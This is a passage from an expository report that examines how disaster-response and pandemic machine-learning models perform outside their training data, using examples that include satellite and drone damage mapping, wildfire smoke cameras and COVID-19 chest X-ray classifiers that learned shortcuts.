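P_d describes how damaged buildings look, and P_n describes how undamaged ones look. A new disaster can change either description. For example, a fire may reduce a house to a patch of ash, while a hurricane may tear off the roof but leave the walls standing. A new disaster can also change only π, with damaged and undamaged buildings each looking the same as before.

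A damage map can become much less precise when the share of buildings that are damaged changes, even if the classifier's error rates don't. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of damaged buildings and wrongly flags 10% of undamaged ones everywhere. In a town of 10,000 buildings where 60% are damaged, it flags 4,800 damaged buildings and 400 undamaged ones, so about 92% of the flagged buildings are damaged. In a town of the same size where 5% are damaged, it flags 400 damaged buildings and 950 undamaged ones, so precision falls to about 30%, and about seven in ten crews sent to flagged buildings would find them undamaged.

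The damage count is also wrong. The classifier flags 5,200 buildings in the first town, where 6,000 are damaged, and 1,350 in the second, where 500 are. The first town has twelve times as many damaged buildings as the second, but its uncorrected count is only about four times as high. Dividing aid between the towns in proportion to these counts would send too much to the second.

If only π has changed, the model's odds of damage for each building can be corrected by multiplying them by the new odds across all buildings divided by the old. Suppose a model comes from disasters where 60% of buildings were damaged, and it gives a house a 90% probability of damage, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a town with 5% damage, the multiplier is (0.05/0.95)/(0.60/0.40), or about 0.035. The odds fall to 0.32, a probability of 24%. Nobody knows the new share on the first day, so someone has to estimate it from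 the images or from a labelled sample. The first-place team's thresholds roughly made this correction, using the type of disaster as a proxy for π.

The share of damaged buildings also helps explain an odd result in BRIGHT. In the second-place team's validation, "damaged" was by far the hardest class, with an average precision of 0.038. On the unseen disasters it was the easiest class for every leading team, at roughly 0.24 to 0.34. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the mix of buildings in the two test events, where damage was common. Average precision tends to be higher when a class is more common, even if the model is no better at recognising it.

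### Two fires in Los Angeles

Wang and colleagues trained a model on 14 disasters from xBD and tested it on three others without adaptation. Its F1 score was 41% on a wildfire, 39% on a tornado and 30% on a volcanic eruption. The training data included wildfires but no tornadoes, so training on the same type of disaster seems to have helped little, although one event of each type is a small sample.

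The next test used two fires that struck Los Angeles in January 2025. The Eaton Fire damaged 14% of the 26,280 buildings in the study area, and the Palisades Fire damaged 65% of 7,799. The unadapted model labelled almost every building undamaged, and its F1 score was below 1% at both fires. Its accuracy was 86% at Eaton and 35% at Palisades only because those were the shares of buildings that were undamaged.

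Recall does not depend on how common damage is, so a change in the share of damaged buildings cannot explain this failure. The damage, the houses or the satellite images must have looked different. More pretraining did not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues started from RemoteCLIP, a model pretrained on a large collection of captioned overhead images, and it also lost accuracy on new disasters until they adapted it.

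### Floods in new places

Flood-mapping models seem to lose somewhat less accuracy on a new disaster. *Topology-aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) used Sen1Floods11, a collection of satellite images of 11 floods, and held out the Bolivian flood for testing. With ordinary training, the overlap ratio between the mapped and the true flood fell about 12%, from 0.489 on a random validation split to 0.430 in Bolivia. Here too, validation on familiar events was a poor way to choose between methods. Another training method scored almost the same in validation, 0.484, but only 0.357 in Bolivia, and the method that did best in Bolivia was second in validation.

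The fall is probably smaller because open water looks much the same everywhere. It is dark in radar images because a smooth surface reflects the signal away from the satellite. But rivers and reservoirs are equally dark, so a model needs an image from before the flood to tell which water is new. Flooded streets and woodland are even harder to identify, since walls and trees also return the signal. Results on aerial photographs are less encouraging. *Cross-Geography Generalization of Machine Learning Methods for Classification of Flooded Regions* (2022) reports an F1 score of only 0.57 for a standard segmentation network tested across regions.

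Training on a wider range of floods may help. *GEOID-Flood* (Chiriaco, Barco and colleagues, 2026) covers 219 floods in 65 countries and reserves those from February and March 2026 for testing, so that no earlier dataset could contain them. Models trained on its data did better on these recent floods than models trained on existing datasets. Large pretrained models had a consistent but modest advantage over conventional models.

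Chiriaco and colleagues also kept adjoining areas together when they divided the data, since several older flood datasets split tiles at random. However, they prepared the images and labels of the 2026 floods in the same way as their training set, so some of the advantage may come from this match, which a rival dataset could not have. Of the 219 floods, 140 are in Europe, which leaves less evidence about the places where official flood maps are scarcest.

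### Training on the new disaster itself

One way to handle differences between disasters is to train a new model for each one, as Microsoft's AI for Good Lab does. Juan Lavista Ferres, who heads the lab, told Fortune (2025) after the Myanmar earthquake that disasters, places and satellite images vary too much for one model to work in every situation. The lab has turned its procedure into HASTE, a free web platform for analysts who do not write code. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) describe the platform in detail in *HASTE*.

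HASTE offers two methods, and both need only images from after the disaster. The first works like this:

1. The platform joins the satellite images into one map and fetches existing building outlines from open datasets.
2. The analyst draws shapes on the map to mark examples of background, intact buildings and damaged buildings.
3. The platform trains a small network on those pixels, from this scene alone.
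4. The network labels every pixel in the scene, and the platform computes, for each building, the fraction of its pixels that the network calls damaged.
5. The analyst looks at the result, adds labels where it is wrong, and trains again.

The platform also computes the damaged fraction within 10 and 20 metres of each outline, to account for rubble that has spilled outwards and outlines that are slightly out of place. If a large district is plainly unharmed, the analyst can mark it with one rough shape, and training then penalises any damage the network predicts there. This reduces false alarms with little effort. One round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours.

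In the second method, a pretrained vision model converts each building into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. The analyst clicks on a few buildings and labels them, and a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, scores the rest. The classifier starts working after three labelled buildings and updates within seconds. The method can detect damage only inside a known building outline.

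Robinson and colleagues tested the second method on xBD with different numbers of labels. They measured performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen damaged building gets a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Share of available labels used | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HASTE with DINOv3-SAT features | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | – |
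| HASTE with MOSAIKS features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | – |
| One network for all disasters (ResNet-50) | 0.77 | – | – | – | – | 0.88 |

One per cent of the labels is a few dozen buildings per disaster. With 5%, the best features do about as well as a conventional network trained on every label. But the comparison changes two things at once, because the conventional network was used for all the disasters, while HASTE fitted a new classifier to each. MOSAIKS, the weaker row, is the platform's default. ROC-AUC does not depend on the share of buildings that are damaged, so a model that scores 0.92 could still produce a map full of false alarms where damage is rare.

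### HASTE in the field

HASTE and the workflows that preceded it have supported 31 disaster responses since early 2023. The lab has published recall and precision for some of these responses.

| Response | Recall | Precision | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Rolling Fork (US), March 2023 | 80% | 86% | Field data |
| Hurricane Melissa, Black River (Jamaica), October 2025 | 96% | 82% | Expert reading of images |
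| Hurricane Melissa, Montego Bay (Jamaica), October 2025 | 86% | 71% | Expert reading of images |
| Cyclone Gezani, Toamasina (Madagascar), February 2026 | 97% | 79% | Expert reading of images |
| Toamasina again, March 2026 | 83% | 87% | Expert reading of images |

These results are much better than those of the unadapted models, but the last column matters for interpreting them. An expert who looks at the same image as the model will miss the same hidden damage, so agreement between them can overstate how much of the real damage the map contains. An outside team compared the lab's map of the 2023 earthquake in Turkey with ground truth for health facilities. Robinson and colleagues report that the map rarely flagged an undamaged facility (its specificity was 94%) but found only 43% of the damaged ones. One cause is that the method did not count rubble outside a building's outline as damage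 to that building.

The lab mapped the city of Toamasina twice. It estimated that 55% of the larger buildings were damaged in February and 43% in March. Many buildings classified as damaged in February were classified as undamaged in March, which could have been due to repairs, clearer images, or differences between the two models. The March images also covered less than half the area, so the lower percentage does not measure recovery.

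After the earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, the lab mapped about 72,000 buildings along the coast and flagged 8,400 as damaged, or 12% of those free of cloud. Robinson and colleagues give no recall or precision for that map, and when the flagged share is this low, classification errors can distort the count substantially. If HASTE had the same error rates as the classifier in the two-town example, a flagged share of 12% would mean that only about 3% of buildings were damaged. HASTE's error rates may be far lower, but measuring them requires a labelled sample. The lab used such samples for Jamaica, and reported 18,000 damaged buildings in Montego Bay, with a range of 15,000 to 20,000.

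Catholic Relief Services and Caritas Venezuela used the Venezuelan map anyway to choose where to send help first, and the United Nations' humanitarian office passed it on to others, according to Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026), which relays a Microsoft report. The same article repeats Microsoft's statement that HASTE maps informed decisions within an hour of an earthquake in Colombia in August. That is hard to reconcile with the first method, which needs an hour or two for a single round once images exist. The quicker method might explain the speed, if a satellite passed over in time.

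The timing is best documented for the Lahaina fire in August 2023, when images became available at 9 a.m. and the lab delivered its assessment by 1 p.m. Robinson and colleagues say assessments usually take hours to days after images arrive. Even a fast assessment can miss buildings under cloud, which hid 65,000 of 110,000 buildings in Black River.

### Adapting an old model without new labels

Four hours is a long time for people under rubble, so it would be useful if an old model could adjust to a new disaster by itself. Domain adaptation methods attempt this, usually with unlabelled images of the new event.

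Many methods that adapt a model without labels from the new disaster try to make the new buildings resemble the old ones in the model's internal description. Wang and colleagues explain that this can backfire when damage rates differ. If 60% of the old buildings were damaged and 5% of the new ones are, the two populations can match only if many intact new buildings end up looking like damaged old ones. Other methods train the model on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, which can reinforce early errors. One of these, TPDS, reached an F1 score of 76% on a volcanic eruption but 24% on a wildfire, where the model had scored 41% before it was adapted. Another method without labels, PLUE, classified 96.5% of buildings correctly in the same wildfire, but an agency cannot know in advance which result it will get.

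Wang and colleagues propose a compromise called PANDA, which requires an analyst to mark only a few damaged buildings. The classifier trained on past disasters stays fixed. PANDA assigns provisional labels to the remaining buildings and trains on the high-confidence ones. This training adjusts the numerical description of each image so that the old classifier labels damaged buildings from the new disaster as damaged. Wang and colleagues compared PANDA with the alternatives on the two Los Angeles fires.

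| Approach | Labels from the new fire | F1, Eaton | F1, Palisades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, unchanged | None | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Adaptation without labels (DCPL) | None | 62.5% | 71.8% |
| Ordinary supervised training | 25 damaged, 25 undamaged | 52.9% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary supervised training | 50 damaged, 50 undamaged | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| PANDA | 50 damaged | 93.3% | 83.5% |

Adaptation without labels recovered a great deal, which shows that what the old model had learned was still usable. But the results of this method at Palisades varied by about 17 points between repeated runs, compared with less than 2 for PANDA. Ordinary training on a hundred local labels came close to PANDA at Palisades, which supports the idea behind HASTE. With 400 marked buildings, PANDA reached 92% there. Nobody has tested PANDA and HASTE against each other. Experts produced the reference labels for both fires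 by correcting maps from Microsoft's lab.

Labeling a few dozen examples takes much less time than waiting for a clear image. The labels are useful even to an agency that plans to use its old model unchanged, because they can also be used to test it. At Eaton, checking the old model against fifty buildings that an analyst knew to be damaged would have shown within minutes that it was missing nearly all of them.

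## What happened when these systems were used in real responses and exercises?

Microsoft's lab has published recall and precision for several of the disasters it mapped with HASTE. The developers of the drone system that Florida's emergency managers used in 2024 reported how the images were transferred and where the work stalled, but not how many of the labels were correct.

### From flight to decision-maker at Debby and Helene

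Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) write in *Challenges and Research Directions* that they know of no disaster before Hurricanes Debby and Helene in which emergency managers used machine-learning damage labels made from drone images. State and local agencies chose where to fly the drones based on their own needs, and researchers at Texas A&M University ran their model on whatever suitable imagery came back. This imagery came from one flight after Debby and two after Helene. Pennsylvania's emergency agency also gave the researchers photographs, taken from a crewed aircraft, of flooding from Debby's remnants.

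| Place | Storm | Date in 2024 | Ground sample distance | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branford, Florida | Debby | 6 August | 4.51 cm | 14.1 GB |
| Tioga County, Pennsylvania (crewed aircraft) | Debby's remnants | 16 August | 9–11 cm | 456 GB |
| Mayo, Florida | Helene | 27 September | 1.65 cm | 7.01 GB |
| Dekle Beach, Florida | Helene | 28 September | 25.3 cm | 0.015 GB |

In Florida the work went like this:

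1. A state drone team photographed the area from above, and mapping software stitched the photographs into an orthomosaic.
2. The imagery went to the researchers over Starlink, a satellite internet service, or FirstNet, a mobile network for emergency services, when more urgent tasks allowed.
3. The researchers, who were not at the scene, ran the model on the orthomosaic and the existing building outlines.
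4. They inspected every result by hand.
5. The managers received coloured maps and damage counts, and from Helene onwards also spreadsheets and PDFs that they could open without mapping software.

Manzini and colleagues report that Step 3 took the model about 18 minutes in total for 415 buildings. Step 2 took about a day each time. The researchers had hoped the model would bring decisions forward by at least a day, because managers normally look at drone images a day or more after the flight. The delay in receiving the images was about as long as the time the model was supposed to save. In Pennsylvania, the delay was at the receiving end, because the researchers had to download 456 gigabytes through a web browser.

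During Hurricane Helene, someone carried one map to the managers by hand, and the researchers could not run the model on it until the drone teams had gone home. The paper doesn't say which map. If it was the Mayo map, no damage labels from Helene reached a manager while the teams were in the field, because the researchers withheld the Dekle Beach results.

### Shrunken images and misplaced outlines

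The Dekle Beach file was tiny because the team had shrunk the map to send it. File size falls with the square of the resolution, so a map at 25.3 centimetres per pixel has about 1/235 as many pixels as a map of the same ground at 1.65 centimetres per pixel. This makes shrinking very tempting when managers are waiting. People can still partly read a shrunken map, but the model had been trained on much finer images, and its output was unusable.

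After the response, they obtained the full-resolution images and reran the model. The label changed for 82.6% of the buildings. They also corrected the building outlines, making 13 adjustments by hand to align 46 outlines with the image, which changed 39.1% of the labels.

Both percentages come from this one village and correspond exactly to 38 and 18 of 46 buildings. With so few buildings, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 69% to 91% and 26% to 54%.

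Neither figure measures correctness, which Manzini and colleagues say their study doesn't assess. But when two runs give the same building different labels, at least one label is wrong, so the 38 disagreements mean that at least 38 of the two runs' 92 labels are wrong. Most of these probably came from the shrunken image, but nobody went to Dekle Beach to check. The eight buildings on which the runs agreed could also have the wrong label.

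The 39.1% is not a loss of performance, although Manzini and colleagues describe it as one in their other paper on the deployment. The same paper contains a better measurement of that loss. On 4,092 buildings from four disasters held out of training, the model's macro F1 was 0.511 with corrected outlines and 0.492 with uncorrected ones, a difference of only 0.019. (Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five damage classes, and random guessing scored 0.175.) The outlines in Dekle Beach may have been further out of place than usual. Many labels can also change without much effect on the score, since a model that is often wrong will sometimes swap one wrong label for another.

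### Driving the data to a faster connection

The same bottleneck had appeared two years earlier at Hurricane Ian, when drone teams made 281 flights in a week and collected 636 gigabytes. *Quantitative Data Analysis* (Manzini, Murphy and Merrick, 2023) reports that data managers had to drive hard drives to universities and emergency centres with fast connections. Thomas Manzini, who develops the damage model, says in Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* that his team quickly overwhelmed Starlink's capacity.

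During the Hurricane Ian response, the average mission produced 8.5 gigabytes of data, and half of the missions were within 12 miles of base. Manzini and colleagues estimate that a wireless link would have to carry at least about 8 gigabytes an hour, or 17.8 megabits per second, to deliver data faster than a car. The largest mission produced 233 gigabytes, but 95% of missions produced no more than about 60, so ideally the link would carry 60 gigabytes an hour, or 133 megabits per second. A home broadband connection can sometimes reach that speed, but a satellite dish that several teams share in a flooded county may not.

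Some of the data from Hurricane Ian was unusable or lost. A software fault tilted one drone's camera by 45 degrees when it should have pointed straight down, which ruined two mapping missions. Another drone lost power over Fort Myers Beach, and its crew could not recover the aircraft or its images.

After each deployment, Manzini and colleagues have recommended running the model on a computer beside the drone team and sending only the labels, which take up almost no space. But if a specialist at a distant university has to compare the labels with the images in step 4, before a manager sees the labels, the images still have to be sent unless the specialist travels to the site.

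### CURSE'26, an exercise with very little damage

On 19 May 2026, Florida State University held a full-scale exercise called CURSE, in which drone teams in Florida and Missouri flew over their home areas and sent maps to a central cell in Tallahassee. The damage model, now called CLARKE, was part of the standard procedure. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports CLARKE's results on nine maps with 320 buildings and about 50 kilometres of road.

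The name refers to a newer building model with a different network architecture from the 2024 model, so the exercise can't show how good the labels from Debby and Helene were.

The building model scored a micro F1 of 0.834. Micro F1 pools all the buildings, and when each building gets exactly one label, it equals the share of correct labels, here about 267 of 320. Only 31 of the buildings had any damage, and none of it came from a disaster. A program that labeled every building "no damage" would have scored higher, at 0.90, assuming the graders recorded the other 289 as undamaged.

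The model made about 53 errors. At most 31 of these could have involved damaged buildings, so it must have mislabelled at least 22 intact ones. It didn't label all of those as damaged, because it also has a fifth label, "un-classified". It gave that label to a long factory building with no visible damage and to buildings photographed in the long shadows of early morning or late afternoon.

These results don't show whether CLARKE would find wrecked houses after a hurricane, because the exercise had no hurricane-wrecked houses. Even for the damage that was there, 31 buildings are too few to measure recall precisely. A model that found 25 of them would have a recall of 81%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 91%. To avoid worrying residents, the organisers sent most drones over industrial parks, public facilities and empty countryside, whereas the flights after Debby and Helene covered rural homes.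 The people who built the model also decided which labels were correct.

Manzini and colleagues call exercises strong tests of the workflow and weak tests of the model's judgement of damage. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that building assessment with CLARKE is "mature" and should perform well in new places. Their evidence for new places is two maps from Missouri with 117 buildings in total. The earlier version did badly after a real flood in Pennsylvania, which they attribute to the lack of mountains in the training data. The Missouri result is good evidence that the model doesn't raise widespread false alarms in an intact Midwestern town, but it doesn't show much about how well the model would assess damage there.

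An undamaged town is a useful test. Agencies send drones where they expect damage, so every map in the training data shows some. As drones become cheaper, managers will want to confirm that a district is undamaged, and a model trained only on damaged areas might falsely detect damage there.

The exercise also showed that slow connections can delay results. On a powerful desktop computer, the model took three and a half minutes per map to process both buildings and roads. The organisers estimated that uploading a map took about an hour, even though no phone masts in Florida were down.

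### Roads that were not damaged

The road model did much worse. It marked 35.3% of the total road length as damaged, or roughly 18 kilometres, while a manual check of the images found about 5%, or roughly 2.5 kilometres. On one small map, it labelled nearly 80% of the road length "total damage". Even on its best map, it marked twice the expected share of road as damaged.

Misplaced road lines seem to have been the biggest problem. The model needs each line to run down the middle of the road, and when a line is a few metres to the side, the model grades the verge instead. Shadows, fresh dark tar and overhanging trees also caused errors. Nearly two thirds of the road length marked as damaged was on one map of a dense urban area, which had more of all these problems than the rural roads in the training data.

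The lack of a disaster does not weaken the evidence that the model labels good roads impassable, but it leaves unknown whether the model would identify a road that had washed away. In a response, false reports of damage on this scale could send an ambulance on a long detour or make a village look cut off when it isn't. Manzini and colleagues conclude that the road model is not ready for use.

### Who was using it by late 2026

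Texas A&M (2026) announced in November that 125 responders from 63 agencies, in 14 states and Puerto Rico, had trained on CLARKE, up from 91 people from 57 agencies about a year earlier. The university presented CLARKE's road analysis as a way to plan safer routes, six months after the developers had found it unfit. They may have improved it since, but agencies should ask for the test results.

After the first course, 21 of the 91 trainees answered a survey. Nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no. The university still cites only Debby and Helene as field use. The developers wrote after CURSE that the building model was in position for Florida's 2026 season.

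Responders asked only one question about accuracy during the training. Manzini told Data-Smart City Solutions that emergency managers in tabletop exercises were willing to work with 50% accuracy if the answer came within a day. This is his account of what they said, and it doesn't specify which errors they would accept. At Debby and Helene, that one-day limit had already passed before the model started.

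Two companies also surveyed Saipan and Tinian in the Northern Mariana Islands from the air after Super Typhoon Sinlaku, while phone and internet networks were down. They collected about a terabyte of images, ran them through a damage model and assessed 4,135 homes within ten days of landfall. They say such a survey usually takes one to two months. The Red Cross used the results to decide on grants for people whose homes had major damage or worse. These figures come from the companies themselves, in an announcement by FlyGuys (2026) that gives no error rate. The four damage classes it lists add up to exactly 4,135, so either the count leaves out undamaged homes or the model found none. These uncertainties matter because the damage labels affect who receives grants.

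Cost and paperwork also slow adoption. *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026) lists long procurement, integration with older systems, cybersecurity and training as obstacles. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency estimated that rebuilding parts of its crisis management software would take two to three years and cost $16 million to $25 million, and chose to move it to an existing commercial service instead. Even an accurate new damage model has to fit into software like this.

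### Valencia, October 2024

On the evening of 29 October 2024, the flood in the province of Valencia carried away the gauge on the Poyo ravine, which drains through some of the worst-hit towns. A gauge that fails this way sends its last readings while the flood is still rising, so any program that fills the gap with the latest value will show a steady water level from then on.

Drones later took over part of the work. In IFEMA's *Interview with Captain Borja Varela of the Emergency Military Unit* (2024), Varela says that drones gathered information in places that were hard to reach, which helped the Spanish unit decide where to send rescuers first, and that they produced 3D maps of the damage. Scientists from Spain's national research council (CSIC) flew their own drones. By 15 November, 17 days after the flood, they had published an online viewer that let anyone compare the Poyo ravine before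 and after (CSIC, 2024).

The scientists described their system the next year in a paper on real-time damage assessment after flash floods (announced in CSIC, 2025). *Modelos de IA para la detección y cuantificación de lodos post-DANA* (Xanxo Prilló, Román Vázquez and colleagues, 2026) describes models that members of the same institute have since trained to find and measure the mud left by the flood, using drone and satellite images. These models are more useful for clean-up than for rescue. At a meeting in Valencia in January 2026, speakers were still calling for closer cooperation so that such tools could work in real time (University of Valencia Science Park, *Specialists warn of delay in the application of drones*, 2026).

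Manzini and colleagues know of only two drone damage-assessment systems used in real operations, their own and the Spanish one. Before CURSE, each had covered four maps. Eight maps are too few to establish an error rate for real disasters, especially when nobody has checked most of them on the ground. In the United States, the CLARKE team has started to address this by comparing drone data from Hurricane Ian with federal inspectors' assessments, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

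### Cameras that watch for wildfires

Wildfire cameras have been used in the field for far longer. ALERTCalifornia, which the University of California San Diego runs with the state's fire agency, Cal Fire, and other partners, has more than 1,200 cameras. Software searches their images for smoke, a trained person checks each alert, and Cal Fire decides whether to send a crew.

The network's record lacks a consistent count of the fires it detected first. In KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026), Phillip SeLegue, Cal Fire's intelligence chief, says the cameras detected 915 fires in 2025 before the public reported them. In a camera maker's announcement, SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California*, he says the system raised alerts for 3,600 fires that year and was ahead of emergency calls more than half the time. That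 would be over 1,800 fires, about twice as many. The two figures may measure different things, but neither statement includes a counting method.

Neither statement gives a detection rate, which would require a list of all the fires that started, including those that the cameras missed and people reported. Dispatch records could supply such a list. Without one, the positions of the cameras set an upper limit. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) looked at 817 fires that started in California in 2024 and found 49.8% of them within 10 kilometres of a camera and 92.8% within 32 kilometres. The calculation assumes that a camera sees everything within its range, so the real detection rate must be lower. The paper argues for a network of drones as an alternative, but this assumption favours the cameras.

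The time gained can be large. On 11 September 2023, the system raised an alert near Grass Valley at 5:19 a.m., 42 minutes before the first emergency call. Firefighters arrived before the call and kept the fire to less than a quarter of an acre, according to the university's account in Ya Libnan's *While families sleep, AI helps firefighters spot the first signs of danger* (2026). Arizona's largest utility, which rents cameras from Pano AI, gets alerts about 45 minutes before the first call on average, one of its meteorologists says in the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026).

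That average would be too high if the utility left out fires that a caller reported first. The cameras are also mostly in remote areas where nobody is likely to report a fire for a long time, so the figure wouldn't apply to a suburb. In its first season, ALERTCalifornia's software detected fires before emergency calls came in only a little more than 30% of the time. It is even harder to tell whether the early alerts kept fires small, because many fires stay small anyway. Pano AI says its technology detected 725 US fires in 2025, but that is the vendor's own count.

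### False alarms and faint smoke

Everyone involved agrees that false alarms happen, but these accounts include no figures on how often. Pano AI's software once mistook a snow blower on a Colorado mountain for smoke. The company's head told KBIA that a person now reviews every alert before it goes out, to avoid sending crews false alarms during fire season. False alarms still take up the reviewers' time. If 1,240 cameras each took one picture a minute and the software wrongly flagged one picture in a thousand, reviewers would have to check nearly 1,800 false alarms a day.

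Laboratory tests suggest some causes of false alarms. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set the thresholds of two small detectors with the aim of catching 95% of images with fire or smoke. Fog in a forest, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom set them off. Several false alarms came from fixed cameras on hillsides, where the detectors marked a small spot near the horizon. Some of these spots may have been real smoke that the images' labellers missed.

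The same test shows that an overall target can hide the most important failure, which is missing smoke when there are no flames. Early-warning cameras usually capture smoke alone first, but the two detectors found only 91.8% and 91.4% of those images, compared with over 99% of images with both flames and smoke.

Large general-purpose models are no substitute so far. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six of them on camera frames from 17 fires of 2026, taken 5 to 40 minutes after the plume had become visible. They found 51% to 64% of the smoke. With a reference frame for comparison, they found 55% to 74%, but four of the six also raised more false alarms, on 2% to 6% of the clear frames. None of these models runs on the camera networks, and the exact figures are uncertain because the test covered only 17 fires. But even the best result missed about a quarter of the plumes at least five minutes after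 they became visible, which loses much of the time the cameras are meant to save.

### Night, existing smoke, wind and satellites

ALERTCalifornia says its software is particularly valuable at night, when few people are awake to notice a fire. The Grass Valley alert, which came well before sunrise, supports this, but it is only one case, and the network's statement includes no nighttime detection rate. Daytime results can't substitute for one, because at night a camera may pick up the glow of flames instead of smoke.

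The accounts from Cal Fire, the utilities and the vendors also include no figures for days when a second fire starts in a valley already filled with smoke from the first. Such days are common in bad fire seasons, and detection is probably harder on them because the existing smoke reduces the new plume's contrast and the plume is the same colour as the haze around it.

América TeVé's *EEUU usa inteligencia artificial para combatir incendios forestales* notes that early wildfire alerts help much less when hurricane-force winds drive the flames, as they did in Los Angeles in January 2025. Early alerts also help less in cities, where people report fires within minutes. Patrick Roberts of the research organisation RAND says in the same report that even after an accurate alert, people must decide whether to send help, where to send it and whether to evacuate.

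In *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires*, Tracy (2026) reported on both technologies during one of the worst US fire seasons in a decade. Satellites can watch areas that no camera covers, but there is even less evidence of how well they work than there is for cameras. Google publishes fire boundaries that show where a known fire is burning, which is easier than detecting a new one. Detecting very small fires is still a design goal for the FireSat constellation, and a fair test would compare the satellites' alerts with the times at which cameras and callers reported the same fires.

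## What did the COVID-19 pandemic show about models built in an emergency?

In the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers gathered the data for their models in haste, from mixed sources and with doubtful labels. X-ray machines and microphones mostly worked as usual, so the problem differed from smoke or darkness, which spoil an image before it reaches the model. Many of the models did very well in their developers' own tests, but other researchers found that much of this success came from how the data had been put together.

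### Working sensors, hurried data

PCR tests, which look for the virus's genetic material, were scarce in some places in 2020. X-ray machines were fast, fairly cheap and widely available, so several groups proposed sorting arriving patients by chest X-ray, according to *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*. The European Society of Radiology strongly advised against X-rays as a first-line test. Reading the X-rays reliably took very experienced radiologists, and a model was supposed to remove the need for them.

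Training a model to detect COVID-19 from X-rays requires labelled X-rays of infected people, and few existed because the disease was new. Many researchers used public collections that anybody could add images to. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* that nobody could know whether the patients in those images had COVID-19.

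Even a laboratory test gives an imperfect label. *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19*, a review from October 2020, gives the sensitivity of PCR as 71% to 80%. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have the disease and PCR finds 75% of them. The other 75 infected patients are then labelled negative, and they make up about a tenth of all the negative labels. If a model correctly identified those 75 patients as infected, scoring it against the PCR labels would count each one as an error. The same review describes a model for CT scans, with a sensitivity of 90%, as more sensitive than PCR. If the labels came from PCR, scoring the model against them could not show that it was more sensitive.

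A pandemic also lasts long enough for the data to change while a model is in use. During COVID-19, people began wearing masks, governments changed the rules on who could get a test, and vaccines and new variants altered the symptoms. Event shift, which affects a flood model when the next flood comes, can therefore affect a pandemic model within a single outbreak.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

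In shortcut learning, a model bases its answers on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed how this happens by rebuilding the kind of dataset that several published X-ray models had used.

1. They took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. The positives were 408 images cropped from journal articles and websites. The negatives were 112,120 images from a single US hospital.
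2. The collections differed in ways that have nothing to do with the virus, such as the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, the height of the shoulders in the picture, and stray arrows.
3. Every positive came from one collection and every negative from the other, so a consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. Training rewards whatever reduces errors, and a letter in the corner is as good for that as a faint shadow on the lung.
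4. The held-out test images came from the same two collections and carried the same marks, so the model scored well.
5. At a new hospital, infected and uninfected patients get the same letter, and the shortcut stops working.

The models lost half of their predictive performance when DeGrave and colleagues tested them on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Performance was measured with ROC-AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The half must refer to the margin above 0.5, because a model that lost half of its whole score could do no better than guessing.

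To see what the models relied on, the researchers mapped which pixels most influenced their answers. The maps often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, only a handful had as large an effect. The factors come from one pair of images, so they are examples, not averages.

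Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did models trained on the images from Valencia and tested on the first dataset. The Valencia images came from one region and one research team, which should have made shortcuts less likely, but the positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from one, in different years. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites Pedrosa and colleagues, who also found that models scored high within a dataset and much lower between datasets.

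Two of the usual remedies work less well here than for damage maps. Some domain adaptation methods train a model to ignore which collection an image came from. If all the positive images come from one collection and all the negatives from another, the model has to ignore the disease too. Testing at another hospital helps, but some shortcuts also work there. In both datasets, patients were positioned differently in the positive and negative images, so part of the score that remained in Valencia may have come from that difference. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing all the X-rays the way future users will.

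A later method checks a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that respond only to a given property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate infected from uninfected patients, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Tests for sharpness and contrast don't detect other shortcuts, such as the letters marking left and right on an X-ray or the patient's posture.

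### Sixty-one papers and no usable model

Roberts and colleagues searched for every paper from January to early October 2020 that described a new machine-learning model for COVID-19 on chest X-rays or CT scans. Of 2,212 search results, 319 were relevant on a full reading, and 61 of those (62 in the published version) documented their methods well enough for a detailed review. The team judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

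| Weakness | Papers |
|---|---|
| High risk of bias in at least one respect | 54 of 61 |
| High risk of bias from the choice of patients | 45 of 61 |
| Validation only on data from the same source as the training data | 47 of 61 |
| No published code | 48 of 61 |
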